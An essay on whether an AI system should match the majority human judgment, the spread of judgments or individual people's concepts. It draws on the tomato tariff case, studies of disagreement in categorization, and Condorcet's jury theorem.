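# Majority Judgment or Spread of Judgments: Which Human Concepts Should an AI Match?

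## What it means to match human judgments

People who speak the same language sometimes apply the same word to different things. This makes it hard to check a claim that an AI system has learned "the human concept" of harm, fairness or fruit, because somebody first has to decide whose usage counts. A customs dispute over tomatoes illustrates the problem. In the spring of 1886, John Nix and his co-plaintiffs imported tomatoes from the West Indies into New York. The tariff act of 1883 put a 10 percent duty on vegetables and let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, who collected duties at the port, charged them the vegetable duty, and they sued to get the money back. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), classing the tomato as a vegetable.

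Justice Horace Gray's opinion, which FindLaw reprints, grants that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas, but Gray thought this irrelevant. Neither "fruit" nor "vegetable" had a special meaning in the trade, so both had to take their ordinary meaning, and "in the common language of the people" all these foods are vegetables, which people eat with the main part of dinner and not as dessert. Nobody counted how many people spoke this way. The court heard two witnesses with thirty years each in the business, admitted dictionaries only as aids to its own memory, and otherwise treated ordinary meaning as something judges know without proof. The trial judge had been more specific in his 1889 ruling, which appears in Counsel Stack's copy of *Nix v. Hedden*, and tied the popular meaning of "vegetable" to "this particular community". Any claim about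 ordinary meaning depends on some such community, the reference population, and if the court had used botanists, Nix would have got his money back.

Suppose someone had run the survey, and 60 of 100 people called the tomato a vegetable while 40 called it a fruit. A customs officer either charges the duty or doesn't, so the 40 have no effect on the outcome. An AI system that talks to all 100 people doesn't have to pick one answer, so its developers have to decide how it should treat the judgment of the 40.

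### What a concept is, and how anyone measures one

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Concepts* (2005) describes the most common view in cognitive science, on which a concept is a mental representation, a component of thoughts much as a word is a component of sentences. Others hold that it is an ability: to have the concept of a cat is to be able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. There is also a tradition going back to the logician Gottlob Frege that treats concepts as abstract meanings, which exist outside anyone's head. For comparing people with machines the first two views are the more practical, and a rough working definition can straddle them. A concept is the representation or ability with which a person, or a model, sorts things into those that fall under a word and those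 that don't. (Whether two thinkers who sort alike thereby share a concept is a further dispute.)

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* that no complete account of how people represent concepts exists, so researchers have to measure them indirectly. Researchers can ask people to classify things, as the tariff did, to judge similarity (is a whale or a penguin more like a finch?), or to say which features apply (is a penguin majestic?). Each method gives a partial view. Similarity judgments, for example, depend on the respect in which people compare things. A penguin is like a whale in where it feeds and like a chicken in having feathers. Marti and colleagues, whose participants differed even over common animals, argue that this partial view matters little for detecting variation, because people who give different answers must differ in some underlying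 way. Agreement is much weaker evidence that people share a concept, since two people may agree on every question so far and disagree on the next.

A model can also resemble people in summary figures but differ from them on individual concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and language models produce for abstract concepts. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer properties related to emotions and inner states. Even where the overall proportions looked fairly human, the models often produced a given type of property for different concepts than people did. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

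### Three things a model could match

The shares of a group of people who give each possible answer to one item make up that item's label distribution. For the imagined tomato survey it is 0.6 for "vegetable" and 0.4 for "fruit". A developer who wants a model to match these 100 people could mean any of three things:

- The model should always answer "vegetable". This is the majority target, the most common human answer to each item (strictly a plurality, when no answer passes half).
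- The model should answer "vegetable" 60 percent of the time. This is the distributional target.
- The model should answer as one particular person would. This can be called the individual target, and it only gets interesting over many items, since on the tomato alone every person is simply a "vegetable" or a "fruit".

Gray's list of foods helps show why the number of items matters. Suppose the 60 people sort by the kitchen and call tomatoes, cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas all vegetables, while the 40 sort by botany and call all five fruit. Every food then has the same 60–40 distribution. A model that answers "vegetable" with probability 0.6, independently for each food, reproduces all five distributions exactly. But its five answers all agree only about 9 percent of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Otherwise it gives a mixture that none of the 100 people would give, such as calling the tomato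 a fruit and the cucumber a vegetable.

Researchers use both the distributional and the individual target. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in learning from disagreement, in which teams built systems to label texts that people label differently. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict which label a specific annotator, identified by an ID, would choose. In one item, a man named Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated how sarcastic the reply was on a scale from 1 to 6. Two gave it a 1, one a 2 and one a 3. The majority target is therefore 1, and the distributional target puts half its weight on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3.

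For another item in the competition, four annotators rated whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5, so there is no most common answer. The average is 1.25, which suggests that all four mildly agreed the questions are alike, when two thought they were and two thought they weren't. The distribution keeps all four ratings but not who gave which. Anyone who has each person's labels can add them up into a distribution, and can usually read a majority off it, but can't work back from the majority to the individual labels. At least two teams in the competition built their predicted distributions this way, by predicting each annotator's labels first.

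### How a language model gives an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the end, a process called sampling. The probabilities first come from pretraining, in which developers train a large neural network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then turn the network into an assistant through post-training, which uses example instructions with suitable responses and feedback on the network's answers, and can change the probabilities a good deal.

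Classification works by the same mechanism. Jurafsky and Martin describe giving a model the opening "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative". The same method works for a sentence that breaks off after "In ordinary speech a tomato is a kind of". Suppose the model gives "vegetable" 0.6 and "fruit" 0.4, ignoring all other words. The model meets the majority target if the user always takes the likelier word, and the distributional target if the user samples. So whether this model "matches people" depends partly on how the user gets an answer from these probabilities, and a test that only looks at the likelier word gives the same result for a model that gives "vegetable" 0.99. For the individual target, the usual method is to put a person's earlier answers into the prompt (the text the model continues)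 and then ask about a new item.

None of these numbers is guaranteed to match survey results. Pretraining fits a model to what people write, and how often people write that a tomato is a fruit may differ from the share who would say so if asked.

Besides a model's answers, researchers study the vectors inside it, which are long lists of numbers. For instance, they check whether two things have nearby vectors when people judge them similar. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) caution in *Concept Alignment* that this kind of resemblance does not guarantee that the model uses human concepts in a human way. Good answers don't guarantee it either. The paper mentions an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Its labels agree with people's as long as the wolves stand in snow, and the error only appears with a wolf on grass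 or a husky in snow.

### Why concepts matter for values

Most discussion of AI alignment is about getting AI systems to act on people's values, but Rane and colleagues argue that concepts have to be aligned first. For example, young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more liquid than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult who understands volume will struggle to agree with such a child on how to divide juice fairly, though both may want to be fair. Similarly, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist could both use the word "motion" but hardly be able to discuss it, because the Aristotelian means changes of quality and the Newtonian means the mechanics of moving bodies.

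People can usually assume a lot about what others mean because they have similar bodies and experiences. They share less with an AI system, and Rane and colleagues don't think that its fluent English makes up for this. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Training on human feedback may not solve the problem either. It changes a system's behavior based on how people rank its outputs, but how much it changes the system's concepts is unknown. *Alignment Games* (2026) makes the related point that when people work alongside AI, shared language can hide differences in how they interpret a concept.

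I say "may" advisedly.

The failures that Rane and colleagues cite come from image classifiers and a self-driving car. They show that such mismatches happen, but not how common they are in current language models.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, states the argument mathematically. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what someone wants from what they do. The standard version computes P(R | ζ), the probability that a person has reward function R given the path ζ they took. It assumes that the person plans with T, the true account of which actions lead where. The paper instead computes P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the simplified account that the person actually plans with.

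The paper's example is Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food place. She can reach the bakery's courtyard only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who assumes that she plans with T concludes that she likes fast food better. The paper bounds the resulting loss in performance by γ·|R|max/(1−γ)² times the largest difference between T and T̃, where |R|max is the largest possible reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. The factor in front of |R|max is 90 when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. This is an upper bound, so the usual loss may be smaller. In simulations on three small grid mazes, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference for walkers like Alice, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 human participants watched the same paths, their inferences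 were much closer to the joint method's.

Alice's case is relevant to the choice of target because an observer needs her own account to understand her. If 60 of 100 locals knew about the unlocked building, an observer who relied on the majority's account would still misread her. Extending this from mazes to words seems fair, though it is an analogy, since Alice lacks a fact and doesn't dispute where a word applies. For example, a shopper who classifies food botanically might ask an assistant to buy no fruit. An assistant with the majority's concept would bring tomatoes, and when she sends them back, it may conclude that she dislikes tomatoes.

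The same difficulty affects anyone who describes a model's goals in human words. A report that a model "avoids harm" is informative only if whatever drives the model's behavior picks out roughly the things that people call harm. Since people disagree about what counts as harm, the researcher needs a standard for what counts as a match.

Rane and colleagues propose measuring how much understanding humans share and requiring at least that much of an AI system. They imagine a study of the word "apple" which finds that most adults think of a red, sweet apple, a large proportion also think of Granny Smiths, and a smaller proportion think of yellow apples. These people still understand each other, and someone who had a red apple in mind switches easily on hearing that the speaker meant a green one. The proposal doesn't say whether a model should match the distribution of people's answers, what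 a listener can safely assume (which is closer to the most common answer), or what a particular speaker means.

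## Why people classify the same things differently

A 60–40 split over whether a tomato is a vegetable can arise in two ways. Each of the 100 people might say "vegetable" on six days out of ten, or 60 of them might always say "vegetable" and the other 40 never. The survey result would be the same, but only the second group has a lasting disagreement. The first case is within-person variation, where one person gives different answers to the same question at different times. The second is between-person variation, where people consistently differ from one another.

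### Wavering and disagreement

For a yes/no question, let p be a person's chance of saying yes, and let μ be the average of p across the population. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the variance of an answer from a randomly chosen person splits into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1−p) + variance of p across people

The average of p(1−p) is the within-person part, and the variance of p is the between-person part. They always add up to μ(1−μ), because the first is μ minus the average of p² and the second is the average of p² minus μ². The total therefore depends only on μ, the overall share of yes answers. Any population that splits 60–40 has a total variance of 0.24, however much of that comes from individuals wavering. A survey that takes one answer per person doesn't provide enough information to work out how the 0.24 divides.

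Asking twice can. A person with chance p gives the same answer both times with probability 1 − 2p(1−p), so the within-person part is half the rate at which people contradict themselves. The total is half the rate at which two randomly chosen people contradict each other, and subtracting gives the between-person part. Here are three populations that all answer 60–40:

| Population | Average of p(1−p) | Variance of p | One person gives the same answer twice | Two people give the same answer |
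|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody has p = 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| Half have p = 0.9, half have p = 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 70% | 52% |
| 60% have p = 1, 40% have p = 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 100% | 52% |

The method assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem more consistent than they are, and someone who changes their answer because they learned something in between will seem to be wavering.

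A model that meets the distributional target by answering "vegetable" 60 percent of the time behaves just like each member of the wavering population. It doesn't behave like anyone in the divided population, because each person there always gives the same answer, while a user who asked the model ten times would probably get both.

### Borderline members

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton undergraduates whether each of 540 things belonged to a category (is an apple a fruit?), then asked them again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category. The 30 agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members, such as chairs for furniture, and about unrelated things, such as cucumbers for furniture. They disagreed with each other about things in between, such as bookends, and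 often changed their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and nonmembers. Koriat and Sorka (2015) count both the disagreements between people and the changes in their own answers among the findings that challenge the view that people categorize by rules.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed 482 of the items and found that for 324 of them, about two thirds, the share of yes answers lay between 5 and 95 percent. This is weak evidence of how often people disagree in daily life, since the experimenters chose the items to cover a range. But the tomato is not an isolated case. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, describes an earlier study by Hampton in which people narrowly included seaweed among the vegetables and narrowly excluded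 tomatoes, which Justice Gray had ruled were vegetables.

In Hampton's reanalysis, a single threshold curve based on typicality predicted about 86 percent of the variance in the share of yes answers. But more students accepted the tomato and the olive as fruit than the typicality ratings predicted, and fewer accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish. Hampton suggests that people give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality than when they decide membership. So a single person can have several considerations for one word, and which of them prevails may depend on the question.

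Hampton also points out that figures pooled over a group mix differences between people with variation in each person's own answers, which is the problem in the table above. He reports that McCloskey and Glucksberg's students, asked again a few weeks later, changed their answers most often on the items that split the group. This rules out the fully divided population, in which nobody ever switches, but doesn't establish the purely wavering one. For an item that splits 50–50, pure wavering would make half the students change their answer between sessions, so any lower rate could reflect some stable disagreement.

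### Different cut-offs or different criteria

Stable disagreement can arise because people draw the line in different places or because they use different criteria. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) call the first vagueness and the second ambiguity. Suppose everyone thinks a sport has to be strenuous. Hiking is more strenuous than darts, so a lenient person counts both as sports, a stricter one counts only hiking, and nobody counts only darts. This is vagueness. If some people care more about rules and competition, they will accept darts more readily than hiking. This difference in criteria is ambiguity in Verheyen and Storms's sense, even though "sport" has no separate dictionary senses here.

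These two forms produce different patterns of answers when each person judges many items. If everyone uses a single criterion, researchers can put the items in one order, and each person says yes to everything above some point in it, apart from a few errors. Researchers need two orders if people use two criteria. Verheyen and Storms analyzed the answers of 250 first-year psychology students in Leuven, who had judged 24 items for each of eight categories, circling 1 for members and 0 for nonmembers. Their statistical model sorts the students into groups. Each group has its own order of items, each student has a personal cut-off, and the chance of a yes rises the further an item lies above that cut-off. They fitted the model with one to five groups and chose the number using a score that rewards a close fit but penalizes each added group, which adds 24 item positions to the model.

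The students formed a single group for fruits, vegetables and furniture, two groups for fish, insects, sports and tools, and three for sciences. The two sports groups contained 51 and 49 percent of the students, and the smallest group in any category, one of the two for fish, had 52 people. The larger fish group thought whales were more likely than oysters to be fish, and the smaller group thought the reverse. To find out why the groups differed, Verheyen and Storms had five other students judge which attributes applied to which items. Physical exertion mattered to both sports groups. For the group more inclined to call darts a sport than hiking, it also mattered whether an activity has rules, takes place indoors and is done individually.

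The method is designed to detect divisions like the one in the imagined survey, where 60 people sort by culinary use and 40 by botany. No such division appeared in the Leuven students' judgments of vegetables. They seem to have shared one ordering of items from more to less likely vegetables, but differed in where they drew the line. However, the scoring rule is conservative and could miss a small group who sorted by botany.

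Even where the model found several groups, the groups ranked the items similarly, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.91. Verheyen and Storms concede that the method tends to impose separate groups on what may be a smooth range of emphasis. They also don't know whether a student would take the same view of sports on another occasion. If not, some of the apparent difference between people is variation within each person, whose view stayed the same during the questionnaire but would change later.

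### Disagreement over clear cases

*Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people agree when there are no awkward items like bookends and oysters. It used cartoon faces that the researchers could make as clear or as unclear as they liked. These were Chernoff faces, simple drawings with eight adjustable features, such as the mouth, the eyebrows and the width of the face.

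In the first experiment, 253 people made the faces. Each chain began with a random face. One participant used a slider to change one feature so that the face looked as happy as possible, then the next participant changed another feature, and so on for 80 steps. In other chains, participants tried to make the face look as sad as possible, or to make a face they were as unsure about as possible. In the second experiment, 684 new participants each rated 20 of the resulting faces on six sliders, for happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, fear and disgust.

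People disagreed more about whether the emotion was positive or negative when the faces were unclear. The average distance between two people's ratings was 0.88 for unclear faces, compared with 0.72 for happy faces and 0.71 for sad ones. But on the happiness slider alone, people differed more about the happy faces than about the unclear ones. For sadness, they differed only slightly less about the sad faces than about the unclear ones. People agreed most about labels that plainly didn't fit. For example, ratings of happy faces had an average standard deviation of 0.46 for sadness, compared with 0.59 for happiness.

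Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement has two sources. They argue that a borderline face is equally unclear to everyone, which should produce low confidence and wavering, while disagreement over a clear face comes from differences in people's concepts. They rule out the possibility that ratings simply spread out toward the top of a scale, because among the happy faces, those with higher happiness ratings produced less disagreement.

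Without reported repeat ratings of the same face by the same person, we can't tell how much of the disagreement on either kind of face came from individuals wavering. Among the Leuven students, some disagreement over borderline items was stable because people used different cut-offs. So we can't assume that disagreement on unclear cases comes from individuals wavering and disagreement on clear cases from differences between people. A slider also measures degree, so two people who put the same grinning face at different points on the happiness slider may both call it happy without hesitation.

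### Counting the variants of a concept

Marti and colleagues asked about familiar things, and they asked each question twice. They recruited 1,799 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Half of the participants judged ten animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale), and half judged ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Joe Biden. Each person was assigned one target. Someone assigned the finch, for example, saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch.

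People gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, while agreement between different people averaged 50 percent. By the formulas above, the within-person variance is 0.06 and the between-person variance is 0.19, so stable differences between people make up about three quarters of the total.

The 50 percent figure is probably too low. The paper explains it as the chance that two people picked at random agree, and gives a range of 33 to 62 percent across concepts. But on a two-way choice, two people from a large group agree at least about half the time however the group splits, so 33 percent can't be a plain agreement rate. An average of 50 percent would also mean that nearly every choice split people almost evenly, yet the paper's data include choices on which more than 80 percent agreed. If the true figure were 70 percent, stable differences would still account for 60 percent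 of the variance. Memory may have raised the 88 percent figure, since the repeats came within one sitting, and a gap of weeks might have lowered it.

To estimate how many variants of each concept there were, Marti and colleagues used a clustering model. It works as follows:

1. Each person's first answers about a word become a string of 36 zeros and ones.
2. The model considers ways of dividing the people into clusters, and starts with a preference for few clusters. The rule behind this preference is called a Chinese restaurant process, after diners who choose a table. People arrive one by one, and each joins an existing cluster with a chance proportional to its size or starts a new one with a small chance, which for the nth person is 1/n.
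3. Within a cluster, everyone has the same underlying chance of each answer to each question. Marti and colleagues set the expected amount of noise so that two answers drawn from the same chance agree 88 percent of the time. Two members of a cluster should therefore agree on about 32 of the 36 choices, as often as one person agrees with herself.
4. A computer program starts with everybody in one cluster and reassigns people one at a time, over and over, favoring divisions that explain the answers well without too many clusters. The divisions it visits, after an initial stretch that the researchers discard, show which numbers of clusters are plausible.

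The third step of the method deals with wavering. If answers varied no more between people than within one person, one cluster would be enough.

With nearly 100 people sampled per word, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two random people shared a cluster ranged from 14 to 70 percent across the animals and from 13 to 33 percent across the politicians. So for at least one animal, most pairs of people shared a cluster, which the cluster counts alone don't show.

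There is some reason to doubt the lower counts, because the rule in step 2 gives an average of about five clusters among 90 people (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to 1/90) before any answers are considered. But Marti and colleagues also ran the model with a prior that treats all divisions as equally likely. That prior favors higher counts, because far more divisions of 90 people have twenty-odd clusters than have five, yet it led to similar ranges. The ranges must therefore depend mostly on the answers.

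Marti and colleagues then used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If f₁ clusters contain one person and f₂ contain two, the basic version adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) unseen clusters. For example, if four of ten observed clusters have one member and two have two, the estimated total is about 14. Estimates of this kind ran up to 50 variants for some words, and the paper's main claim, that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants, rests on them. The formula is sensitive to people who end up alone in a cluster, and a careless participant can look just like someone with a rare concept, so the counts within the sample are more reliable than these estimates.

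A second experiment used features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. Each of the 1,000 judged 105 adjectives for two animals or two politicians, twice, and they gave the same answer both times in 86 percent of cases. The model found 6 to 11 clusters for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone thought seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but split over whether he is interesting.

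The overall ranges are close to those of the first experiment. Marti and colleagues also report that the number of clusters for each word matched well between the experiments, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers in these ranges would typically also score around 0.9. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) have since applied the clustering to language models in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*.

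### Are the clusters concepts?

Because people can compare animals in different respects, two people who know the same things about penguins and identify the same birds as penguins can still end up in different clusters. If one judges all 36 pairs by habitat and the other by anatomy, each will give almost exactly the same answers when asked again. Asking twice removes the noise but can't show whether the remaining difference comes from their concepts of penguins or from how they understood "more similar".

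The feature experiment avoids this problem but has another. People who disagree about whether Trump is interesting may have different ideas of what "interesting" means. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that on several theories of concepts the meaning of "Trump" depends on the meanings of such features anyway. On those theories the difference is conceptual, but it is unclear whether people differ in what they mean by "Trump" or by "interesting".

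Some of the differences also look like ordinary differences of belief. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, says people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, "presumably because they haven't lifted a penguin." Someone who lifts one and changes her mind has learned something about penguins. Her concept of a penguin may have changed too, depending on how much of what she believes about penguins is part of it, which philosophers disagree about. According to the article, no one confuses penguins with albatrosses. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who wasn't involved in the study, told the magazine that people do share something, but that what they attach to words may be more idiosyncratic than researchers thought.

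The number of clusters also doesn't quite measure how many variants of a concept exist. The model groups people by their full set of answers and has no dimension along which they could differ by degrees. If people varied smoothly in how much weight they give to habitat, the model would have to cut that range into pieces, as Verheyen and Storms fear theirs does. A cluster is a set of people whose answers are about as similar to each other as one person's answers on two attempts. Marti and colleagues expect more questions to reveal more variants. They may well be right, but then the count depends partly on the length of the questionnaire.

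Three of the same researchers, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, tested classification more directly in an earlier study, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (2019). They had 104 people choose between opposites for deliberately awkward cases, such as whether "A murderer is killed" is justice or injustice, or whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. They later repeated each case in different words ("An individual who is almost 18"), and people gave the same answer 86 percent of the time, after the researchers had excluded nine whose consistency was 70 percent or lower. The clustering found about five variants per word, for both everyday and political words. This count is weak evidence of variation, because with half the participants assigned to each set of words, the prior alone would produce between four and five. With the prior that treats all divisions as equally likely, the clustering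 found about seven. People mostly kept to their answers even though the questions were written to divide them, which is better evidence of stable differences.

### How many people think they are in the majority

In both studies, participants also guessed, for every question, how many people out of 100 would agree with them. In the 2023 experiment, the average guess was about two thirds, and it stayed near that level whether nobody agreed or 80 percent did. It clearly rose only when actual agreement was above 80 percent. The guesses had a rank correlation of 0.45 with actual agreement, so they weren't random, but most participants whose answer almost no one shared still thought they were in the majority.

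Part of this overestimate is unavoidable, since someone whose answer nobody else shares can only guess too high. Two thirds is also a sensible guess for a person who has no idea how many others agree, but such guesses are a poor guide to which answers are common. The judges in *Nix v. Hedden* relied on their own sense of how people speak. If they were like these participants, they would have been about as confident even if most of the country disagreed with them.

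## The majority judgment as the target

The majority target for each item is the answer that the largest share of the reference population gives. With more than two options, that share can be well under half. For example, if four answers get 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent, 60 percent of people didn't give the target answer.

The choice of options can also change the winner. Suppose 40 of 100 people call the tomato a fruit, 35 call it a vegetable, and 25 call it a "salad vegetable". "Fruit" wins, even though 60 people chose some kind of vegetable.

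Researchers usually have only a few answers per item, so ties are common. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) used Emozionalmente, a collection of 6,902 Italian speech clips in which people act one of seven emotions (counting neutrality). Five listeners per clip said which emotion they heard. At least three agreed on 5,771 clips. On another 416, the winning emotion had only two votes, and the remaining 715 ended in a tie. Giordano and colleagues gave each tie to whichever emotion came first in their list of categories, so the order of that list determined the "majority answer" for about a tenth of the clips.

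Five votes can also produce the wrong winner without a tie. If a population splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no item, a random group of five will favor the minority's answer 32 percent of the time.

### When voting cancels out errors

The classic argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of people vote on it. Condorcet's jury theorem makes two assumptions:

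- Each person is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- Whether one person is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, it is 65 percent for three voters, 68 percent for five and about 98 percent for 101. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group tends to be close to p, which is above one half. A similar result holds for plurality voting among several options, where each person only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.

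If human labels are noisy readings of some fact, there is a very good reason to train a model on the majority's answer rather than one person's. The Emozionalmente listeners provide a partial test, because they could be right or wrong about which emotion the speaker had been told to act. Single listeners named that emotion 66.4 percent of the time, and the plurality answer of five listeners matched it on 79.1 percent of clips.

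Voting helped, but less than it could have. If every clip had been equally hard, and mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the six other emotions, the plurality would have been right about 92 percent of the time. But listeners mostly confused particular pairs, such as fear with sadness and joy with surprise, and some clips were harder than others. Equal difficulty would have produced unanimous correct votes on 13 percent of clips, but the actual figure was 26 percent. When an emotion won outright with only two votes, it matched the intended one 48 percent of the time. If an actor's fear sounds like sadness to most people, asking more listeners will only make "sadness" more likely to win.

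Secret ballots don't guarantee independence. People who have never met may still have seen the same evidence, and the encyclopedia entry also lists shared language and concepts among the common causes that make people right or wrong together. In a more careful version of the theorem that allows for such causes, larger groups still do better, but a very large group is right only about as often as the circumstances favor the truth.

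The theorem also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. There is one for whether penguins are heavy. For the tomato, the correct answer could be the convention of the language, with each speaker's judgment as evidence of that convention. This seems reasonable where nearly everyone agrees and the exceptions are slips. But usage makes the convention, so if usage splits 60–40 and both sides are consistent, the convention itself may be split and both sides may be reporting it accurately.

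Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, reverse Condorcet's reasoning by using the vote split to infer how likely each voter was to be right. In a large group that meets his independence assumption, a 60–40 vote means that each voter had either about a 0.6 or about a 0.4 probability of being right. In the second case, the majority is almost certainly wrong. They also describe an electorate that is 90 percent white and 10 percent black, where a racially charged proposal wins by 90 to 10. Here neither estimate would be believable, because people are more likely to have voted along racial lines than to have each had a 90 percent chance of finding the truth.

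The same check works for concepts. If the 60 people who call the tomato a vegetable are the ones who sort foods by culinary use, the 60 percent measures how common that criterion is. Polling a million people would make the figure more precise but wouldn't add evidence that the tomato is a vegetable.

A stable split doesn't always mean that each side is correctly applying its own criterion, because people can be consistently mistaken. Someone who thinks penguins are light may say so every time. Condorcet's argument still works for such errors if different people's errors are independent, but it fails when both sides are correct by their own criteria.

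Some jury theorems allow each voter to have a different correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people voting on what is in their own interest, where the collectively correct option could be the one that is correct for most of them. The same reasoning gives a modest justification for matching the majority judgment about a word, because voting removes slips, such as a botanist absent-mindedly calling a tomato a vegetable, and finds the answer that fits the most people's own concepts. If that answer fits 60 of 100 people, it is still wrong for the other 40. Majority voting also ignores how much the answer matters to each person, so the entry also discusses adding up the value of each option to everyone instead. By that measure, the minority's answer can be better if the 60 barely care and the 40 care a great deal.

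### When there can be only one answer

Many uses of a classification require a single answer. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, just as the customs officer had to classify the tomatoes one way or the other. If everyone must get the same answer about the tomato, "vegetable" is wrong for the fewest people. This argument holds even when people consistently disagree about an item, because it doesn't assume that the minority is mistaken. For a choice between two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure that meets a short list of minimal conditions, including equal weight for every vote. List and Pettit recount this theorem in one of two companion papers titled *Aggregating sets of judgments*.

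But needing a single answer from a model is a poor reason to train it on single answers. Giordano and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of existing speech models, some on the plurality emotion for each clip and others on the full distribution of listeners' votes. On test clips, the two kinds were about equally good at picking the plurality emotion, with accuracies of 0.731 and 0.736 when calculated for each emotion and averaged over the seven. The classifiers trained on distributions gave probabilities much closer to the listeners' votes. Their Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probabilities and the vote shares, was 0.162, compared with 0.236 for those trained on the plurality.

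The best classifier trained on the emotions speakers were told to express scored 0.825 at recovering them, while the best one trained on the listeners' plurality label scored 0.746 at predicting it. Giordano and colleagues caution against calling the second classifier worse, because the two predict different things. If a speaker was told to act surprised, and three listeners heard joy and two heard surprise, the intended label is "surprise", the plurality label is "joy", and the distribution is 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise. Someone building an archive of performances might want the intended label, while someone building a search engine for clips that sound joyful might want the plurality label.

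*Beyond Hard Labels* provides similar evidence from language models. In it, Wang and Li (2026) had three models give probabilities for categories of text, such as whether a news sentence states a fact or the writer's opinion. They then estimated quantities like how much more opinion appears in left-leaning or right-leaning sources than in centrist ones. On two of their three datasets, the human reference was the plurality label. When they corrected the models' outputs with a limited sample of human labels, using the full probabilities gave more accurate estimates than using only each model's top category in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The reduction in error ranged from under 1 percent to 21 percent, depending on the combination and the correction method. Without any human labels, the full probabilities did better in only five of the nine. So even researchers who want only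 the plurality answer can lose information by reducing a model's output to one label too early.

The argument from needing one answer is also weaker for an assistant, which can answer different people differently.

### Ordinary meaning in law

Courts often have to interpret a word in one way for everybody, and they commonly choose its ordinary meaning. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, quotes a remark that Chief Justice John Roberts made during the argument of *Facebook v. Duguid*. Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle such questions would be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary speakers of English". This is roughly the tomato survey that nobody conducted in *Nix v. Hedden*. (A result of 60 to 40 would only just establish a majority, since the margin of error for 100 people is about ten percentage points either way.)

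Courts have a good reason to do this. A statute applies the same words to everyone, and people need to know in advance what it requires. The reading most people would give it surprises the fewest. As with the customs officer, the minority doesn't have to be wrong for this to work. But this reason applies only to rules that bind many people at once. When the shopper who sorts food botanically asks an assistant to buy no fruit, only she needs to know in advance how her words will be interpreted.

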